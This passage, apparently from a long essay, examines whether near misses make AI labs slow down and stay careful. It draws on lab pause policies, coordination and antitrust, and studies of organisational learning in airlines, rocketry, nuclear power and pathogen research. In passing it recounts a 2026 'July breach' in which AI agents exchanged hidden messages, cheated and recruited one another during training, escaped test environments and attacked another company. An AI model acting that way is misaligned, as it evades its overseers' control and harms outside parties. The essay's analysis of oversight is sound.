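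The labs are partly to blame. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including one in Massachusetts. A lab that says only governments can solve the problem weakens its case when it lobbies against a fairly modest rule, even if it has honest objections to the bill.

### Whether China rules out a pause

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If he is certain of that, he is in Tan's position, and no warning about shared danger should change his mind. But the strength of his argument depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how long a pause would last. Their best open-weight models trail the leading American ones by some months. American labs could therefore pause for a few weeks, as OpenAI did in August, without losing the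 lead. They would lose it if they added the 51 months that Gan's common rule would require, unless China slowed down too.

A long slowdown would therefore need verification. Some experts told Nolan that a deal could resemble nuclear arms control, with each side accepting limits that the other can check. Tan thinks monitoring would help while the rival is clearly far from a dangerous system, because the leader would then have time to put safety first. Near the end of the race, however, monitoring could make things less safe, because a country that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. He would therefore combine monitoring with an agreement to share the benefits of AGI, so that finishing second would be less of a disaster.

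A developer that releases an open-weight model cannot take it back, so an agreement to slow down would have to cover what developers release as well as what they train.

### What promises made in advance were worth

A lab can try to protect itself against pressure by deciding in advance what evidence would make it stop. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal of this kind, also suggested that when one lab's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other labs should pause related work. It cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous abilities, though this was easy to agree to when no lab had to act on it.

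Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might become less safe. That may well be true, and on Tan's assumptions the decision would be rational. But a promise to pause would only matter if competitors kept going, so Anthropic gave it up in the situation it was meant for. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the company's critics cited the decision in November.

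Other promises include an escape clause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce the adjustment. Anthropic's policy once had a similar clause.

There is a reasonable argument for safety framework clauses that let a developer lower its standards if a competitor does. In Abraham and colleagues' model, where two countries choose repeatedly, restraint can last if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. The threat works because both countries start out careful and both lose if the restraint ends. A clause in a safety framework works less well because the developer that triggers it may never have promised anything and may not mind if others lower their standards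 too. With several labs, the least careful one could then lower the standard for all of them.

The record since July is mixed. OpenAI's rule about models with "Critical" hacking abilities slowed its work on Astra, but the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold. In July, several outside experts told Fortune that the breach might already have crossed that threshold, which OpenAI did not confirm. Anthropic paused non-essential training in the summer, although it had dropped its promise to pause.

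So a lab can act without having promised to, and it can abandon a promise it has made. A written rule still helps, because outsiders can see when the lab doesn't follow it. OpenAI probably followed its rule in the first serious test partly because doing so delayed it by months at most. No lab has yet kept a promise when doing so would have meant losing its place among the leaders.

### Attempts to agree on a common limit

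If labs can't risk slowing down separately, they could agree to slow down together. In September the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging all the leading labs to negotiate a pacing agreement at once, with independent checks, because governments were moving too slowly.

Competition law is an obstacle to any such agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal deal among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The worry has some basis, since companies that jointly hold back better products can also keep their profits high. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption that would let labs hold safety talks, while Altman had said that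 safety work need not wait for one. Even a suit that fails can lead lawyers to advise labs against the conversations that an agreement would require.

On 30 November, OpenAI made the most specific proposal so far. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each limit. They adopted Pachocki's suggestion of using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

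This goes beyond the July petition because it names a quantity that labs could measure and compare. It also addresses the problem of hidden progress, if labs report the figures for their unreleased models and someone checks them. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied within four days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, which was fairly generous given how fiercely the two companies compete.

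But Kaplan did not think perplexity was a good measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. The July agents had also learned to cheat and to recruit one another during reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity alone could encourage labs to do more of the training that led to the breach.

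## How long organisations remember a failure

Within three months of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release. Such caution also has to last if near misses are to make labs careful, and a few months are too short to show whether it will. Airlines, railways, rocket builders and drug companies have decades of recorded failures, so researchers can check whether these organisations became safer afterwards, and for how long.

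### How researchers detect learning

The usual method is a regression, a formula fitted to past records that estimates how much one quantity changes along with others. For airlines, it looks roughly like this:

accident rate = a + b × (own past failures) + c × (other airlines' past failures) + controls

The controls are other factors that affect how many accidents an airline has, such as its size and age. If b is negative, airlines with more past failures later had fewer accidents than otherwise similar airlines, which researchers take as a sign of learning. If c is negative, airlines seem to have learned from one another.

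To allow for forgetting, researchers give older failures less weight. If an organisation keeps 90% of a lesson each year, a failure counts as 1 at first, 0.9 a year later and 0.81 after two years. Researchers try several retention rates and choose the one that fits the records best. The method measures only results, so researchers can't use it to tell whether an airline rewrote its manuals, bought better planes or was lucky.

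### Failed and successful rocket launches

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai applied this method to more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, they would lose half the benefit of a failure in about six years and half the benefit of a success in less than eight months.

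This gives some reason to hope that labs will remember July 2026, but launch failures are spectacular, and the same study found that organisations learned little from near misses and small failures. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) gives Desai's example. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. After the same kind of debris destroyed Columbia a few months later, a commission conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

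Successful launches may teach more than Madsen and Desai found. In *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) model American rockets as becoming more reliable with every launch, and they see signs of this in their data. But they assumed the rate at which know-how fades instead of estimating it, so their work can't show how fast organisations forget.

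### Learning that appears in random data

A more serious reason to doubt the result is that a standard regression can show learning where none was possible. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, and used the running totals of successes and failures to predict the next outcome. In most of 1,000 such simulations, past failures appeared to make another failure significantly less likely, and past successes appeared to make failure more likely.

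Suppose, for example, that a company launches ten rockets and, purely by chance, the fifth and tenth fail. If the launches are grouped by how many failures came before them, the first five have none and the next five have one. Each failure moves the company into the next group, so the launch that fails is always the last in its group and has the most successes behind it. In the regression, success therefore appears to lead to failure. The sixth launch had as many successes behind it as the fifth, plus one failure, and it went well, so the failure appears to have made the company safer.

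Running totals also drift over time instead of returning to an average, so ordinary tests of statistical significance produce far too many false positives.

The paper lists the launch study, along with studies of airlines and railways, among those using a similar method. This doesn't refute them, because each differs from the standard version in ways that may reduce the problem. For example, giving old failures less weight should help with the drift. But Madsen and Desai's main finding, that organisations learn from failure and hardly at all from success, is close to what the method can produce by chance alone. Their figure of 89% therefore deserves much less confidence than its precision suggests.

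The same researchers then studied liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. The standard method seemed to show hospitals learning from patients' deaths, but it showed about twice as much learning when the deaths were assigned at random. So they used a simpler test on more than 111,000 operations, checking whether a patient's death within a day of surgery made such a death less likely in the hospital's next operation. The average risk was about 1%, and after such a death the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher.

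That test covered only the next ten operations, so it could miss a lesson that takes months to put into practice. There may also have been nothing to learn from many of the deaths. Kristina Dahlin, who studies how organisations learn, told Copenhagen Business School that most errors do not lead to failures and that many failures have causes other than error. An organisation that treats every bad outcome as a mistake and every good one as proof of skill will learn some false lessons.

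### Why varied accidents teach more

The evidence from airlines is somewhat stronger. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American airlines between 1983 and 1997. It counted each airline's events over the previous three years instead of all its events since the start, which is closer to what critics of the standard method recommend.

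One study examined whether airlines learn more from events with varied causes or from events with similar ones. It sorted causes into 23 types, such as pilot error, maintenance error and bad weather, and measured variety as −Σ p ln p, where p is each type's share of the causes. An airline scores 0 if its events all had the same type of cause, and 1.39 if the causes were split equally among four types.

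Airlines whose past events had more varied causes had fewer events later. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four. About five more past events, also one standard deviation, were associated with only 0.2 fewer. When Haunschild and Sullivan measured variety across all of an airline's events together, the number of past events no longer had a clear effect.

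An airline executive gave an example of how varied accidents might help an organisation learn. Within a year, his airline had one accident because a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and another because mechanics forgot to replace the covers on the engines. The two had nothing obvious in common, so the airline looked deeper and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had made both the pilot and the mechanics hurry. If both accidents had been caused by ice, the airline might have just retrained its pilots.

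Among airlines, having had more errors of one type did not reduce later errors of that type, except in accidents with a single cause. This is a reason to doubt that labs which ignore one warning will heed the next similar one. If a lab's agents escape from closed test environments five times through badly configured software, the lab may get better at configuring software without asking why its agents keep trying to escape.

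The benefit of variety did not extend to the largest airlines, which flew many types of plane. Haunschild and Sullivan suspect that complicated organisations struggle to use complicated information because people in one part do not know what those in another are doing. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff who knew that agents were exchanging messages did not make this clear to the company's leaders.

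The study's main weakness is that it takes the causes of accidents from investigators' reports. If investigators blame pilots less often, the pilots may have improved or the investigators may have become less quick to blame them. Haunschild and Sullivan also saw how accident rates changed but not what each airline did after an accident, so their explanation of why variety helps is partly a guess.

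### Near misses that airlines overlooked

The study closest to the question about AI labs is *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016), which looked at the record of American commercial airlines. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley had already run the experiments in which a harmless near miss made people less careful.

Airlines improved their safety after accidents, whether their own or another airline's, but after near misses they improved only when the danger was obvious. Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) explains that the obvious dangers were events of a kind that had caused accidents before, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. Airlines paid less attention to events of a kind that had not yet caused an accident, such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have been standing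 still. Madsen told The Daily Universe that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry does, but that those they consider harmless "might be slipping through the cracks".

Part of this has an innocent explanation. Some types of near miss that have never led to an accident are harmless, and an airline loses nothing by ignoring them. Airlines also already have procedures for fire and ice, which they can tighten more easily. The result shows where airlines improved, but it doesn't prove they were wrong to do less elsewhere.

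Airlines tend to overlook the kinds of near miss that have never led to harm, and AI labs may do the same. When a team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages in May 2026, that behaviour had never led to an attack on another company. It since has, and labs will probably watch for it closely, but the next serious failure may start with some other behaviour that looks as harmless as those messages did.

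### Learning from other companies' failures

Many companies seem to learn from other companies' disasters as well as their own, which matters because a company may not survive its own. The largest airlines in Haunschild and Sullivan's data became safer as the industry gained experience. However, experience was measured as the total distance all airlines had flown, so it also captures the effects of better technology and stricter rules.

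*Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* covers the accident costs of the largest American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. Joel Baum and Kristina Dahlin compared each railway's accident rate with its aspiration level, roughly the rate it would be satisfied with. Railways close to that level learned mainly from their own accidents, while those well above or below it learned less from their own experience and more from other railways'. Baum and Dahlin think that companies make small adjustments to what they already do when results are about as expected, and search more widely when results surprise them.

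If labs behave similarly, the best time for a lab to learn from its competitors is when its own results have surprised it. But researchers have to infer a railway's aspiration level, and this study also uses a method similar to the one that appears to show learning in random data.

Companies can fail to use even a clear lesson from someone else. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the plane's water deflector five years earlier, which Air France had not made. The Space Review describes a similar failure with SpaceX's first rockets. The first failed because of an aluminium tubing connection, and SpaceX switched to stainless steel, as the rocket maker Convair had done about fifty years before. The second went out of control because its fuel sloshed, which had also happened to an American missile half a century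 earlier. Hardly anyone had written these lessons down, and the engineers who knew them were dying.

In *My Accident or Yours*, a later chapter on freight railways, Dahlin and Baum distinguish imitating another company's response from two routes that depend on an outside agency, which can investigate one accident and make recommendations, or study many accidents and change the rules. AI labs have relied mainly on imitation so far, most clearly when Anthropic searched its own records after the July breach. But labs can imitate only what they hear about, and Google's hacks in May were not publicly known for months.

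### What forgetting does to the risk

The studies of rockets and airlines suggest that lessons last for very different lengths of time. For airlines, Haunschild and Sullivan compared counting only the previous year's events, the previous three years' events and all events since 1983. The three-year version fitted best. It gave full weight to the previous year's events, two thirds to those of the year before, one third to those of the year before that, and none to older events. In the launch study, by contrast, 70% of a lesson from failure would be left after three years. Neither figure is precise, and the airline results hardly changed under the other ways of counting.

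As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose a lab has a 20% chance of a serious failure each year. After a failure, new safeguards cut that chance to 10%, but the improvement fades at one of the rates found in these studies.

| How the improvement fades | Risk in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Chance of another failure within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 41% |
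| By 11% a year, as after failed launches | 10% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 47% |
| By a third of the original each year, as at airlines | 10% | 13% | 20% | 20% | 58% |
| By 66% a year, as after successful launches | 10% | 17% | 20% | 20% | 61% |
| No improvement to begin with | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |

Labs that improve after a failure are all equally safe in the first year, when outsiders are watching most closely. Over five years, lasting safeguards would cut the chance of another failure by 26 percentage points. Safeguards that fade as quickly as the airlines' lessons would cut it by only about a third as much.

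### Why companies swing back

Organisations may lose a lesson because they stop funding the precautions it led to, even though somebody still remembers it. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied this in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). They developed their theory from NASA's two shuttle disasters and tested it on drug companies that introduced new medicines in the United States from 1997 to 2004.

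According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious error, such as withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, failing to get one approved or having to add a prominent warning to its label. Afterwards these companies applied for significantly fewer patents, ran more tests and published more articles about new clinical trials. Over time they became less cautious and turned back to new products. Polidoro said the sample contained no case of a company keeping a sharp focus on both safety and innovation.

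Over the summer, OpenAI delayed research and moved staff to safety work, which looks very much like the first half of this cycle. If the company follows the drug companies' pattern, its focus will shift away from safety again once nothing has gone wrong for a while.

But patents and clinical trials are indirect measures of what a company cares about. A regulator that refuses to approve a drug may ask for more tests, which a company could run without becoming more cautious. Once the company has answered the regulator's questions, it will run fewer tests, and this would look like forgetting. Eight years is also a short time to watch companies learn, forget and fail again.

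The researchers name several causes of forgetting. People who lived through the failure leave, and their replacements know about it only secondhand. New executives arrive with other plans, or a reorganisation breaks up the team that maintained the fix. Investors grow impatient with the cost. Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* adds that the press and public lose interest, and that companies that prevent a similar failure gain a false sense of security.

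This last cause is the hardest to guard against, because it follows from the safeguards working. A lab that had no escapes for a year might have excellent monitoring, or might have needed less monitoring all along, and the managers who set the budget would see the same empty list of incidents. In a simulation by Liu and Triantis, described in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, companies that care more about safety have fewer errors and therefore learn less from failure. The simulation uses no new data, so it shows only that the theory is consistent.

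In *Conclusions*, which draws together research on learning from failure, Dahlin and Chuang agree that successful learning can lead to complacency, but add that too much failure seems to block learning altogether. Blame can also block it. The management scholar Amy Edmondson asked executives how many of their organisations' failures deserved blame, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked how many were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. Staff who expect to be blamed have good reason not to report a near miss.

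### Learning from one event

All these regressions need many failures, but the failures that matter most for AI may happen once or not at all. In their 1991 essay *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz argued that an organisation with little history can still learn a good deal by examining each event in great detail and from several points of view. It can also study events that nearly happened and imagine others that could have. The risk is that everyone comes to agree on a convincing but wrong account, with no further events to correct it.

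The outside investigators of the July breach read what individual agents had written while planning the attack. Labs can also replay an event, as OpenAI did after its model escaped to GitHub, to test whether a convincing account of it is correct.

### How far this carries over to AI labs

Airlines and rocket builders could learn from failure partly because they failed often. No lab has had more than a few serious incidents, but labs have plenty of minor ones and can produce more by repeating a test. In this respect they may be better placed than the industries in these studies, provided the minor failures have the same causes as the serious ones. Joe Carlsmith worries about systems that learn to hide their misbehaviour, which is a reason to think the causes might differ.

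Technology changes much faster at an AI lab than at an airline. Airlines fly the same types of plane for decades, so a lesson about an engine stays useful. OpenAI has released newer models since the July prototype, and what it learned about that prototype's tendencies may not apply to them. Lessons about the company itself, such as who may stop a test and how quickly an alarm has to reach them, should last longer. OpenAI also seemed to apply those lessons best in September.

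People also agree less about the causes of AI failures than about the causes of airline accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents at US airlines and publishes its findings, though the causes of even those accidents became more varied and harder to separate during the years that Haunschild and Sullivan studied. Heidy Khlaaf and OpenAI disagree about how much of the July breach was due to poor engineering rather than the models' training. A lab that settles on one explanation may fix only that problem, and if nothing escapes for a year, it will have no reason to think it missed anything.

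Labs can guard well against forgetting a lesson by building it into software. A test that OpenAI wrote after one failure can run on every later model, even if everyone who remembers the failure has left. The new monitors can work the same way, but they are expensive to run, and somebody has to approve the cost every year. OpenAI's conduct so far is weak evidence of whether it will keep approving it, because even airlines gave full weight to a failure in the first year, though the lessons seemed to fade within three years.

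## Historical cases used as analogies

People who argue about AI usually cite particular disasters and narrow escapes, such as Three Mile Island, the Cuban missile crisis and COVID-19, rather than statistics on airline accidents. They sometimes draw opposite conclusions from the same event. A single case is weaker evidence than a study of 310 airlines, but historians can often trace who received a warning and what they did with it, which the regressions don't show.

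### The United near miss and TWA Flight 514

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles International Airport descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. The pilots had misunderstood the controller's clearance, and their chart did not clearly show where it was safe to descend. United had recently set up a programme that encouraged crews to report safety problems anonymously. The pilots reported the near miss, and United warned its other pilots.

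Six weeks later, on 1 December, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 flew the same approach through cloud and turbulence. Its crew also descended too early, and the plane hit the mountain. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the crash killed all 92 people on board.

According to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, had also heard about the near miss, although people usually tell this as the story of a warning that stayed inside one company. The FAA had no established way to get such a report to every airline quickly, and TWA's pilots didn't hear the warning.

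The crash led to far more change than the near miss had. In May 1975 the FAA announced a national programme in which people could report incidents confidentially and without punishment. Pilots had reason to be wary of telling their regulator about their own mistakes, so the FAA asked NASA to collect and analyse the reports, while the FAA paid for the programme and granted the immunity. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. In the system's first twenty years, NASA counted more than 338,000 reports and no breaches of confidentiality. The system was still running after forty years (Jackman, 2016, *NASA's ASRS Marking 40 Years*).

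That is much longer than the three years or so for which airlines seemed to benefit from their own accidents. A permanent office doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it needs funding. InvestigateWest, a nonprofit newsroom, found that a lack of money limited how many reports NASA could examine in depth, and that only about a fifth of them became public.

This reform was unusually easy. The investigators split over whether to put more weight on the crew's decision to descend or on the controller's clearance, but on either view pilots and controllers had misunderstood each other, and the remedy was inexpensive. People had been arguing for a national reporting system for years, so the FAA already had a proposal. An airline also gives up no commercial advantage by telling its competitors about a confusing chart, whereas a lab that explains how its unreleased model broke out of a test may reveal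 how capable the model is.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

A similar near miss preceded the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant. On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, lost the flow of water that carried heat away from its reactor's cooling system. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened correctly to lower it, but the valve then stuck open and coolant kept escaping. The operators took about twenty minutes to find the problem and block the leak. The reactor was undamaged because the plant was new and running at low power.

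The nuclear engineering writer Jack Devanney points out that Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the Davis-Besse reactor, had supplied a nearly identical one to the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators at Davis-Besse had cut back the emergency cooling while the valve was still open, because their instruments wrongly suggested that the system had plenty of water. In early 1978 a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company did not act on his warning in time.

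Thirteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, the leak went on for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, defends the operators in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

The plant's owner sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for $4 billion, claiming that the regulator had failed to tell it about Davis-Besse. But according to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*, the NRC had listed the event in a routine monthly report sent to every plant, and the court held that this was enough. The plant had received the warning, but only as one item in a list, without an explanation that would have led operators at other plants to act differently. OpenAI's leaders were in a similar position in early July 2026, when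 they knew about the outage on their network but not about the message board.

Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor but released little radiation, so it was a near miss for the people who lived nearby. It had a much greater effect than the 1977 event. In *Three Mile Island*, the historian J. Samuel Walker calls it the most important single event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. The utilities also acted on their own initiative, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. INPO sends experienced staff to inspect each plant, grades what they find and passes on lessons from incidents elsewhere. It cannot close a plant, but utility executives learn one another's grades, insurers take the grades into account, and the NRC can step in if a utility ignores a serious problem.

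The utilities accepted this because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI labs are in much the same position, because a disaster at one would probably bring restrictions on the rest. However, most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so they did not lose customers by helping another plant run safely. Labs compete for the same customers with very similar products, which makes an AI version of INPO harder to build than its advocates tend to assume.

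INPO still exists, but it did not end complacency. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse itself discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining still held back the coolant. The plant's owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone the inspection that would have found the damage.

### Laboratory accidents and a pause that ended

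Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do it to learn how dangerous strains might evolve, but critics fear that an enhanced virus could escape. In 2011 researchers announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, scientists working on the virus then voluntarily stopped and did not resume until January 2013, a month before the US government published new rules.

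This halt is a good precedent for people who want labs to slow down together, because researchers agreed to it without an accident or a law. But the field was small, and nobody was about to lose a market worth billions of dollars. The researchers also lost little by waiting if their rivals were waiting too, and a laboratory that broke the agreement would have had trouble publishing its results.

Three accidents involving dangerous pathogens came to light in 2014, though nobody fell ill. In June, about 80 workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta may have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had not properly killed the bacteria before sending them to colleagues. In July, government staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. The CDC then disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally mixed H5N1 into a sample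 of a much milder flu and shipped it to another laboratory.

In October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, and asked scientists to pause existing studies. None of the summer's mishaps had involved this kind of research. Its opponents had campaigned against it since 2011, and could now argue that if leading government laboratories mishandled anthrax, somebody would eventually mishandle an enhanced flu virus. Near misses in one kind of work led to restrictions on another because a campaign for those restrictions was already under way.

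The pause lasted just over three years. The government had described it as temporary from the start, and when officials lifted it in December 2017, they introduced a special review for experiments expected to create potential pandemic viruses, so they had not simply forgotten the risk. But the review panel considered only a handful of projects in the years that followed, and the agencies that funded the research decided which proposals to send it.

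### The Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis may be the best case for the optimists, although its rivals were more hostile than those in any other case. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for almost two weeks the two countries were close to nuclear war. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exchanged messages that took hours to send, translate and deliver. In June 1963 their governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

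Both measures have lasted for more than sixty years, which is evidence against the view that competition always cancels the effect of a scare. However, restraint protects a country in a nuclear standoff better than it protects a lab in Tan's race.

The test ban also owed a lot to work done before the crisis. Negotiators had been discussing one since 1958, and people in many countries were already angry about radioactive fallout. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from a distance. The two governments could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the treaty and continued them. The crisis did not end the arms race either. Many in Moscow concluded that the Soviet Union had backed down because it had fewer weapons, and by the mid-1980s its arsenal had grown more than tenfold.

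Further down the chain of command, people learned less. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined American military records for his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* and found a series of dangerous accidents during the crisis. On 25 October a guard at an airbase in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence, fired at it and raised the alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistook a training tape for a real attack and reported a missile on its way from Cuba to Florida.

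Seventeen years later, in November 1979, a training program again produced a false warning at the American air defence headquarters, this time of a massive Soviet attack.

Sagan gives several reasons why military organisations learned poorly. The causes of an accident were often unclear, and the officers who explained it had careers and units to protect. Staff left embarrassing events out of their reports, and secrecy kept people in one command from learning what had happened in another. Commanders also tended to blame individuals for faults in the system.

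No accident has ever set off a nuclear weapon or started a nuclear war, and Sagan's critics can take this as a sign that the safeguards worked well enough. He would answer that luck could also produce a long run without disaster, as with NASA's 24 successful shuttle launches before the loss of Challenger. The Air Force did make some large changes, but only after conspicuous accidents. It used to keep bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air around the clock. It reduced these flights after one of the bombers broke up over Spain in 1966 and contaminated farmland with plutonium, and ended them in 1968 after another armed bomber crashed in Greenland.

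The crisis frightened two leaders who had the power to act, but the people who ran the weapons kept having similar accidents. This is a reason not to infer too much from the fear of a lab's chief executive. Sam Altman may have felt the July breach viscerally, but whether a test stops after the next warning depends on staff he may never meet.

### Soares's argument from COVID-19

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares treats the pandemic as a practice run for AI and draws the bleakest lesson from recent history.

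1. COVID-19 was an enormous warning about the danger of pandemics. It killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.
2. Governments could easily have taken at least one sensible step, which was to stop gain-of-function research. They pay for much of it, few scientists do the riskiest kind, and no large industry depends on it.
3. By 2022 they had not taken that step, and they had spent little on preventing the next pandemic, even though people worried about extreme risks had lobbied them to do both.
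4. AI is a harder case, because companies have huge sums at stake and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. A warning shot from AI is therefore unlikely to make governments respond well.

There is good evidence for the third step. The Biden administration's plan to spend about $30 billion on pandemic preparedness failed in negotiations in Congress. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay, puts the number of extra deaths from COVID-19 at 15 to 35 million. It points out that countries have still done surprisingly little about fairly cheap protections, such as stockpiling masks, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and cleaning indoor air.

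The second step is weaker than it looks because scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or came from an animal. Someone who thinks it came from an animal has little reason to see the pandemic as a warning about laboratories, so the failure to ban the research may reflect disagreement about the cause as much as incompetence. Such disagreement could also hinder the response to AI incidents, since people dispute the cause of the July breach too.

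Soares anticipated the reply that advisers who understood the danger were too junior in 2020 and would have more influence next time. He had some sympathy for this view, but doubted that sensible advisers make much difference. Others replied that the pandemic is only one case, and that a government can handle a hard problem well and an easier one badly. A campaigner in Britain found ministers and officials quite open to persuasion during the pandemic.

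Governments have also acted strongly on other threats. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle many former Soviet nuclear weapons. Governments and companies spent enormous sums to keep old software from failing at the start of 2000. NASA began a systematic search for large asteroids in the 1990s, a few years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter. The comet was a rare warning that hurt nobody and still helped bring about a lasting programme. But hardly anyone disputed what an asteroid impact would do, the telescopes were cheap, and no company profited from asteroids.

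Soares's defenders answered that none of these problems was as hard as AI. In their view, the pandemic tested whether campaigners could get a government to do better than governments usually do, and the campaigners failed.

The most important reply here is that labs might slow down even if governments do nothing. Soares seems to have placed more hope in companies than in governments. OpenAI's conduct since July supports that reply, because the company paused training within days, long before any legislature could have passed a law. But this only partly supports the optimists, since the labs say they can't hold back for long without help from governments.

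### What has happened to gain-of-function research since

In 2022 a reader asked Soares whether a restriction on gain-of-function research within the next year would change his estimate. The restriction took four years.

The pandemic prompted the Biden administration to issue tighter rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that they were narrower than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. The rules never took effect. According to Reason (2025), the Trump administration suspended them in January 2025, and in May the president ordered agencies to suspend the most dangerous experiments until a new policy was ready. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped accepting applications for such work within days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related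 to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the order's deadline and more than six years after the pandemic began. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or recreating an extinct one (United States Government, 2026). The ban covers every kind of biological agent instead of a fixed list. A single independent body will review borderline proposals, so funding agencies will no longer judge them alone. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal money for up to five years.

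That is a much stronger response than Soares had seen in 2022, and it counts against the claim that even a pandemic changes nothing. But it has large gaps, because it does not bind other countries or stop privately funded research, which would require further action by Congress. Scientists also dispute how well the government has targeted it. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, about half of the 40 projects the government had suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had worked out its detailed rules.

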